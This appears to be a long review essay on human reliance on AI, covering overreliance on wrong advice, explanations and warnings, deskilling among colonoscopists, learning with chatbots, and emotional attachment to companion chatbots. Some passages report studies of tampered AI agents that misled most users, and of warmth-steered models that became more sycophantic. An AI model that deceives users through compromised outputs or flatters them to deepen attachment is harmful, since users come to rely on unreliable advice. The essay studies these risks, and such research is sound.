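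| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that tested its staff only on right suggestions would see little value in experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half the mammograms wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

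*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that, in medicine, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than their colleagues do, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This partly supports the view that certain groups are at risk, but the important difference here is how much someone knows about the task, which would be hard to judge from their age or a diagnosis.

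Technical expertise did not protect people from the tampered agents. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, technology professionals noticed problems 6.8% of the time and everyone else 9.6%. In one coding task, none of the professionals noticed. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focused on the quality of the agent's work and assumed the agent was working as it should.

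Some experienced people avoid bad advice by ignoring the AI. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI to flag possible polyps during colonoscopies. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors learned to ignore false alarms, though this took them a long time. Most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the system. The mid-career doctors behaved as sceptics would expect, perhaps because they could check each flagged spot immediately. Thirteen interviews can't show how common each pattern is, or whether using the system makes doctors worse at finding polyps without it.

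People can also miss good advice by ignoring AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

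### Explanations

When an AI system explains its advice, the explanation often persuades people to follow it without making them much better at rejecting the system's mistakes, even though explanations could expose bad reasoning.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone got AI advice, and half also saw which words had influenced it. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, those who saw this explanation switched to the AI's answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for those who didn't. When the person was right and the AI was wrong, those who saw the explanation kept their own answer 69.5% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations therefore helped people accept correct advice, but the study found no clear evidence that they helped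 people reject wrong advice.

Other kinds of explanation can do harm. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that when explanations included similar examples, people switched to the AI's correct advice more often but kept their own correct answers against wrong advice less often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with plain-language explanations and 40.0% without them, which isn't a clear difference. The explanations raised the overall share of good decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but according to the paper, this doesn't show that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

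People may do better to look at the evidence behind an AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the evidence said they relied less on the AI, while those who used its explanations said they relied on it more. But the study didn't assign people to use one or the other, so those who used the evidence may have done so because they already doubted the AI.

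### Warnings and forced pauses

Li and colleagues also tested two stronger warnings, each with 60 people. People noticed problems 20.0% of the time with reminders that stayed on the screen and 25.0% of the time with alerts that interrupted them, compared with 8.6% for the fixed disclaimer, which only about a quarter of people remembered seeing. This supports the design view, since changing the screen more than doubled how often similar people noticed problems. But even with the interruptions, people missed three-quarters of the problems.

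The alerts worked best when the advice was easy to check. They raised the rate of noticing from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task and from 6.3% to 40% in a cover letter task. In a trip-planning task, which required more detailed checking, the rate rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Only about 20 people saw the alerts in each task, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern makes sense because a warning is of little use to people who have no practical way to act on it.

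Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who saw the stronger warnings but missed the problem often ended up trusting the system more, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Every agent in the study was compromised, so the results don't show how often the warnings would make people reject good advice.

Forced pauses carry the same risk. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for it or commit to their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that have improved reliance in experiments, and showing the AI's uncertainty among those that had no effect. But *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

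A forced pause can be worth a small loss of accuracy if the AI might later break down, as the 100-case example shows. Suppose the pause makes the person hold firm in seven of the ten cases where only they are right, instead of four, but switch in only 16 of the 25 cases where only the AI is right, instead of 20. Their score falls from 84 to 83 while the AI works well, though their errors where the AI is wrong fall from 11 to eight. After the faulty update, they would score about 69 with the pause, compared with 63 without it.

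People might accept such a pause in a hospital but switch it off when choosing a restaurant. One way to interrupt people less often is to step in only when someone seems to trust the AI too much or too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing explanations that support the AI's advice only when the user's trust is low, so that the explanations don't increase trust that is already too high.

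### Outside the laboratory

Overreliance also happens outside experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six cases that a chatbot had invented. They also used language models to sort 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that the number involving overreliance had grown as AI spread. But such reports can't show how often people miss errors, because unnoticed errors don't get reported and nobody counts the errors that users catch.

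One trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were copying AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A computer program could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers take as evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's assessments directly. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what doctors would have written anyway. The trial also doesn't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

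Laboratory results could understate or overstate how often people notice AI errors in ordinary use. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used people without relevant expertise, and such people may care little about the result. But errors are much more common in many experiments than in a good commercial product. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong about half the time, which gave people many chances to become suspicious. Someone whose AI system is wrong once in 50 uses may stop checking for errors.

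Rare errors also make field studies expensive. The nurse's dose checker makes four errors a year, so researchers would have to follow 25 nurses for a year to see how people respond to 100 errors. A cheaper method is to plant known errors in a small, random share of the system's output and correct any that the user misses before they can do harm. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. In another random share of cases, users could give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so researchers could calculate both measures from Schemmer and colleagues.

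Such a study would have to last at least a year and include both new and long-standing users, while keeping the AI's accuracy constant. If people caught fewer planted errors over time, that would support the fear that relying on AI makes them check it less carefully. Sceptics of that fear, who think people learn when to doubt AI, would be supported if users caught more errors without rejecting more good advice. Showing randomly chosen users a different screen would test whether design affects how many errors they catch, and comparing different kinds of users would show whether the missed errors were concentrated in certain groups. Planted errors might keep people alert, so some users should see them only at the beginning and end.

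## Do skills decline when AI does the work?

AI can leave people less able to work alone in three ways. They may lose a skill they had (deskilling), never acquire it because AI did the work they would have learned from, or keep the skill but give up sooner on hard problems. A loss of persistence can show within minutes, in the number of problems people skip. Most experiments have lasted about an hour or less, so they provide more evidence about learning and persistence than about the slow decay that Bainbridge feared in plant operators.

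### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems help by marking possible growths on the screen.

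Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, which switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) looked back at the work of 19 doctors there, who averaged 27.6 years of experience. It compared examinations from the three months before AI arrived with examinations on AI-off days in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

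The trial randomly assigned which days had AI, but it didn't assign any doctors to go without AI for the whole period, so something else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more often male, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

A harder problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and their diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors. That is possible, but the count excludes the screening examinations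 they stopped doing, so they may not have been busier overall. The change in patients is a bigger worry, because the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases and the researchers could not fully check whether the two groups were alike.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less actively even when working without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. A bad habit can harm patients as much as a lost skill, but it is probably easier to reverse.

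Adenoma detection also fell when the AI was on, from 28.4% of patients before the system arrived to 25.3% (186 of 734). If AI helps and only the doctors' unaided work had suffered, this rate should have risen. Perhaps the doctors' own searching had got so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it. Or perhaps something else, such as the new mix of patients, lowered detection both with and without AI, in which case AI caused less than the full six-point fall in unaided detection. The fall with AI on was not statistically significant after adjustment, so we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

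The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce. The number of advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, hardly changed.

Several doctors and researchers responded in letters to the journal. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may be reallocating skill instead of losing it. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In the same exchange, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials.

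### Later colonoscopy studies

The closest study to a replication found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

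| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. But once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. And the trial could have missed a modest loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a lasting fall of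 up to about five points, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Reply to Henry and East* also reports that doctors in a long-term Japanese study maintained their performance without AI. But that study lasted three years, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and doctors may improve over that time whatever equipment they use. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish finding as a "signal", its term for a result that rests on a single study or a weak design. That seems fair, because the drop is large enough to take seriously but nobody has yet shown that AI caused it.

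### Beginners who learn with AI

Beginners have less skill to lose than experts, but they may miss the practice they need to become experts. In software, the main evidence is a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI users did not finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test without AI, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those who used it in a more engaged way kept more of their learning, but the developers chose how to use it, so keener learners may have chosen the more engaged approach.

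*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with a similar result in mathematics. High-school students who practised with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. A version designed to support the students' own work reduced the harm but did not remove it.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) claims that people who use an AI assistant to write essays accumulate "cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues count it among studies limited to small samples. Less mental effort during a task also doesn't show that an ability has declined, just as using a calculator doesn't show that someone has become worse at arithmetic. To show cognitive debt, researchers would have to test the writers' unaided work well after they stopped using AI. In a separate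 experiment with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much the writers learned, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*.

An experiment with logic puzzles gave a weaker result than the programming and mathematics experiments. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They asked 124 people to solve puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. People worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of AI help, then alone again. A simulated assistant gave the help, correctly revealing one object's position per request. People earned a point for each puzzle they solved. For each request, they lost a tenth of a point in one group and nearly a fifth in another.

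In the final phase all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group with cheap help was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had no AI and 87 for those with expensive help. The cheap-help group's speed and accuracy combined also improved less than the no-AI group's, but the difference was significant only by a lenient statistical test. How often people asked for help did not predict how much they learned, but those who spent more of their time thinking before they asked tended to learn more, although more capable people may have been more willing to do that. Managers who judge people by their performance with AI help may overestimate how well they would do without it.

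The best evidence that AI can help beginners learn also comes from colonoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The researchers think the AI's frequent alerts taught trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. That is plausible, because a trainee still has to look at the growth the AI marks, whereas a student given a finished answer may not look at the problem at all. But with only three doctors in each group and no random assignment, one or two unusually careful doctors could account for much of the difference.

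### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people to find out what happens when AI help suddenly stops. In the first, 354 people received 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

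People who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

This comparison has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI. At the same rate, the AI group would have lost about 44 more. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 75%, so the flaw could explain the whole gap.

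The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems to do without AI at the start, and using those to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of people. The group working without AI also had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, so that both groups had some help taken away before the final problems. Among the remaining 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the others skipped 7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

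The loss was concentrated among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers.

| How people worked in the second experiment | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Asked AI for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked AI for hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 12% | 89% |
| Had no AI | – | 77% |

Some of the poor results among people who asked the AI for answers may reflect the kind of people they were, so they don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. People who had AI and ignored it did much better than people who never had it, even though both groups had solved the problems themselves. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although the groups' scores on the easy problems did not differ significantly. Only the gap between 71% and 77% comes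 from comparing randomly assigned groups.

A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap. Of the 168 people included, those who had used AI solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

These results don't show that using AI eroded people's skills. Thirteen minutes is too short to forget how to do fractions, and the people who worked alone had done a dozen more practice problems. Some people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI without warning. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that getting fast answers makes unaided work feel slower and harder. If that feeling lasts, people may practise less for years, but the researchers tested them only immediately afterwards.

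### Experiments that found no harm

A larger experiment in Argentina found no loss after AI was removed. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a realistic office task. An email from the boss described a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, and participants had to study a report, work out the cause and reply with a solution. The researchers randomly gave some participants an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Participants could earn about 18 dollars in gift cards, depending on how well they did.

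AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more. Everyone then had to explain the cause of the problem to the boss and answer two multiple-choice questions without AI. People who had used AI earlier did no worse than those who hadn't. Among people with less education, earlier AI users scored slightly higher, by 0.17 standard deviations, while the gain among those with more education was too small to distinguish from chance. If AI mainly harmed people with weaker skills, the less educated AI users should have scored lower than the less educated non-users.

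The follow-up questions were about the problem participants had just worked on. Someone who reads a good explanation from an assistant can often repeat it a few minutes later without being able to solve a new problem. Cruces and colleagues therefore treat the follow-up as a check on whether people had merely delegated the work, not as a general test of skill. Liu and colleagues tested people on new problems, which may be why their results differ. In the Cruces study, about 13% of the people who were supposed to work without AI seem to have used it secretly, which would make any effect look smaller than it was.

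Effort mattered here too. People who used the assistant heavily did well on the main task even if they did little work themselves, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 2026 experiment by Contractor and Reyes that found a longer-lasting benefit. In supervised tests of 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Together with the Argentine result, this counts against the idea that any use of AI weakens people, but it is compatible with harm from using AI to avoid the work.

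### Help that leaves the work to the learner

If the harm comes from skipped practice, a chatbot could limit it by giving hints, asking what the student has tried or making them attempt the problem first. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues supports this most directly, because it tested a differently designed tutor instead of relying on students to use an ordinary chatbot well. The redesigned tutor reduced the harm, which also supports the design view. The other evidence for hints comes mostly from people who chose to ask for them.

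Charging for help is another option. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people asked for help about half as often when it cost more, though this difference was statistically weak. They were also faster afterwards than people with cheap help. A school could get a similar effect without charging, by limiting each student to a few full answers a week.

Such limits work only if people accept them. A student who wants an answer can leave a hint-giving tutor and open an ordinary chatbot. Liu and colleagues call measures such as these tutors and shorter hours of use "band-aids", because people are still tempted to hand over the work. They want companies to build AI systems around people's long-term abilities.

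Employers have more control over how their staff use AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice without AI and measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. A hospital that looked only at combined results could miss a decline in doctors' unaided skill until the AI system failed.

### How much unaided skill can patients afford to lose?

Even if AI weakens doctors' unaided skill, patients may still benefit overall. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate by *g* percentage points when it is on, and past use of AI lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, as the Polish study suggests. Let *f* be the share of examinations done without AI. Patients gain overall if (1 − *f*) × *g* is greater than 6 × *f*, which means *f* is less than *g* / (*g* + 6).

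The best estimate of *g* in ordinary practice comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which gave AI devices to 42 randomly selected facilities. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at those facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 comparison facilities. The difference between these changes is 4.9 percentage points.

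| Source of *g* | Gain with AI on, in points | Patients gain if AI is off in fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* | 0.8 | 12% of examinations |
| Veterans study | 4.9 | 45% |
| Trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 14.4 | 71% |

The low figure comes from a randomised trial of 1,373 people, reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, in which doctors found adenomas in more than half of patients even without AI. The high figure may be inflated. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looked good in some trials partly because doctors who had got used to it did worse in the examinations without it.

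The Veterans figure probably understates *g*, because it measures the effect of having a device available, whether or not doctors switched it on. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that about three-quarters of 124 of the doctors surveyed said they used AI in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. If doctors used it in exactly 80% of all examinations and lost six points in the rest, *g* would have to be about 7.6, and the break-even share would rise to 56%. The six-point loss is even less certain. With *g* at 4.9, the break-even share is 75% if the true loss is 1.6 points and 32% if it is 10.5.

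The calculation is hardly necessary for the veterans, because their 4.9-point gain already includes any drop in detection during examinations without AI. Detection improved overall even if some doctors' skills declined during the study. In Poland, detection fell whether the AI was on or off, so no value of *f* would have made patients better off during those months.

An average gain can also hide the patients who are worse off. Veterans' hospitals perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. Suppose the AI raises the detection rate by 4.9 percentage points when it is working, but is unavailable for 2% of colonoscopies, and doctors' detection rate in those is six points lower than before the AI was introduced. Doctors would then find adenomas in about 11,500 more patients with the AI and in about 290 fewer without it. That is a very good result overall, but those 290 patients would have been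 better off if the hospital had never bought the system. A cyberattack that disabled it for months would add thousands more missed cases.

Finding more adenomas is also useful only if it prevents cancers or deaths. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that much of the increase comes from very small growths, that doctors using AI remove more harmless ones, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancers or deaths.

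### A trial that could settle it

The trials now under way probably won't settle whether using AI makes doctors less skilled. The University of Thessaly's *Colonoscopy TRaining With or Without Artificial INtelligence Among Endoscopy Residents* is a randomised trial with only ten trainees. A much larger European trial will measure cancer and deaths, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), but those outcomes can't show whether doctors have become worse at working without AI.

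A better test would randomly assign whole centres to work with or without AI for two years. The AI centres would switch it off for a random tenth of examinations, and researchers would compare these with examinations at the centres that never had it. Both groups should include trainees and experienced doctors. After the two years, the AI centres would stop using AI for several months. If detection recovered within weeks, the doctors had probably picked up a bad habit, whereas a slow recovery would suggest that they had lost skill.

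Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 820 unaided examinations in each group, and detecting a fall half that size would take about 3,400. If AI were off for only a tenth of examinations, the AI centres would need about 34,000 in total to detect the smaller fall, and more to allow for differences between doctors. The Veterans facilities with AI performed 35,399 examinations after the devices arrived, so a large health system could run such a trial.

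Chatbots need a separate trial, because spotting growths on a screen is a much narrower skill than reasoning or writing. Schools could randomly assign classes to spend a year with a chatbot that gives answers, an AI tutor that gives only hints, or no AI. Researchers would then test all the students on new problems, without AI, at the end of the year and six months later, and count how many problems the students skipped. If the students who used the answer-giving chatbot fell behind but those who used the tutor did not, schools would have good reason to choose the tutor.

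## Do chatbots create emotional dependence, or attract people who are already lonely?

Someone who is distressed without their chatbot may have developed the need for it by using it, or may have had that need already. People who want protection for certain groups expect most of the distress among users who were already lonely. If the chatbot's design creates the need, even contented people should miss a warm chatbot more than a cold one. Those who think reliance weakens abilities would expect users to lose the habit of turning to other people. Sceptics expect people assigned to use a chatbot to be about as lonely as people assigned to do without one.

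### Why surveys can't separate cause from selection

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. As in the surveys of distressed users, low mood may have led people to the chatbots, or something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both the low mood and the chatbot use. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) raises both objections to earlier studies of companion apps.

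Chatbot users can be much lonelier than non-users even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that 40% of them use a companion chatbot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Half of the 160 users would then be lonely, compared with 14% of the non-users. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or income, but not for those they haven't, such as a recent divorce.

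Surveying the same people several times shows which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The results depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

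The second result supports the idea that lonely people seek out chatbots, while the first suggests that chatbots may then make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Chatbot use can also come before loneliness without causing it. A man whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in spring and be lonelier by autumn because his wife has left.

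### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, partners, mentors and other roles. Only 439 of them answered a follow-up survey about a year later, a loss of 63%.

Among those who answered, heavier use at the start predicted heavier use, more use for companionship, and more sharing of personal matters a year later. This could be because use leads to more use, or because some people have a lasting need for company. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being later. People who were still heavy users at the second survey tended to have lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of that link.

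The link between heavier chatbot use and lower well-being through less time with others was very small. People whose use was one standard deviation heavier spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation less time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying these gives a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being, which would move an average person down less than one place in a line of 100 people ordered by well-being.

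Even this small link may not be an effect of the chatbot, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. Some users may have talked to a chatbot because they had nobody to see. Dropout could also have biased the result in either direction. It would hide harm if people who were doing badly were less willing to answer, and exaggerate harm if people who were doing well had lost interest in chatbots and ignored the survey. The researchers adjusted some analyses for dropout, but these adjustments depend on assumptions about why people left.

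### Making the same chatbot warmer or colder

Experiments can avoid the problem of selection by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such experiment on attachment. The researchers recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race, and had them talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

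Everyone used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers had adjusted some versions to act as if they were seeking a relationship with the user and others as if they were avoiding one. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step to produce a reply. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, each with one warm reply in which the chatbot talked about itself and one impersonal reply. From these they calculated a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that makes warm replies more likely when it is added partway through the model's calculations. Subtracting the vector makes impersonal replies more likely, and adding only half of it makes the shift toward warmth weaker.

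The researchers steered the models instead of simply telling them to be friendly, because users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked models to change their manner mid-conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

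Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether "liking" and "wanting" a chatbot would diverge. People usually want what they enjoy, but smokers may crave cigarettes long after they stop enjoying them. The researchers measured liking by asking how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each week, they asked people how much they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over.

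| Outcome | Relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the first conversation was | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging the twentieth conversation was | 4 points higher |
| Separation distress, averaged over the month | 6 points higher |
| Feeling understood, averaged over the month | 10 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
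| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference (0.04 standard deviations better) |

The warm models lost most of their lead in engagement, partly because people tired of them and partly because people grew to like the cold ones. Separation distress rose by about two points a week on average across all the models, and faster with the warm ones. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily chats. People also felt less understood as the month went on, especially with the warm models. In a close human friendship, excitement may also fade while attachment grows, but friends usually come to understand each other better.

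Attachment peaked at about half the full dose of warmth, and the strongest dose put some people off. The researchers also scored the warmth of 100 commercial and open models, and the typical one released in 2025 was about as warm as a dose of 0.28. Popular chatbots may therefore be closer to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment than to a neutral one.

These results support the design view, because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, so needier people could not have chosen the warmer ones. The results also suggest another way preference training can mislead a company. A developer who asks people to compare two replies after one conversation will measure the 11-point advantage but miss the decline to 4 points.

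Over the course of the study, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. But the measure captures only the direction of the two trends, so even slight changes would count. Relationship-seeking models produced only about one extra case for every 23 people who used them, so most of the 23% would probably have shown the pattern with a colder model too. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold model.

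Participants' behavior was harder to interpret than their ratings. At the end, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice as high as those of people in a separate study who had talked to it only once. But people given warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people given cold ones, so some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness.

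Four weeks of conversations with a warm model brought no lasting benefit either. People felt better straight after talking to it, but this effect shrank over the month. People assigned to discuss their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to debate UK policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate study, in which people had only one conversation, suggests that discussing feelings did no harm and debating policy did some good, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

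Everyone in the main study used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have been better off without one. Participants were also paid to turn up, so it doesn't show how often they would have come back by choice. In separate tests, steering a model towards warmth made it much more sycophantic, so some of the attachment may have come from flattery.

### Trials with ChatGPT and Replika

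*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by typing, talking to a neutral voice or talking to an engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or topics of their choice. Neither the mode nor the type of topic made a significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

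The participants who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all these measures. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this finding, like one from a survey, can't establish that heavy use makes people lonely. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out that the differences were also small. They add that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all changed anything.

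In a trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players after one week and after two, but not after three.

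Four weeks after the trial ended, only 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the app, compared with 62% of the word-game players. If companion chatbots made most people who tried them dependent, the Replika figure should have been much higher. But the trial recruited people who were willing to use whatever they were given. Someone who downloads Replika after a bereavement may be much more likely to keep using it.

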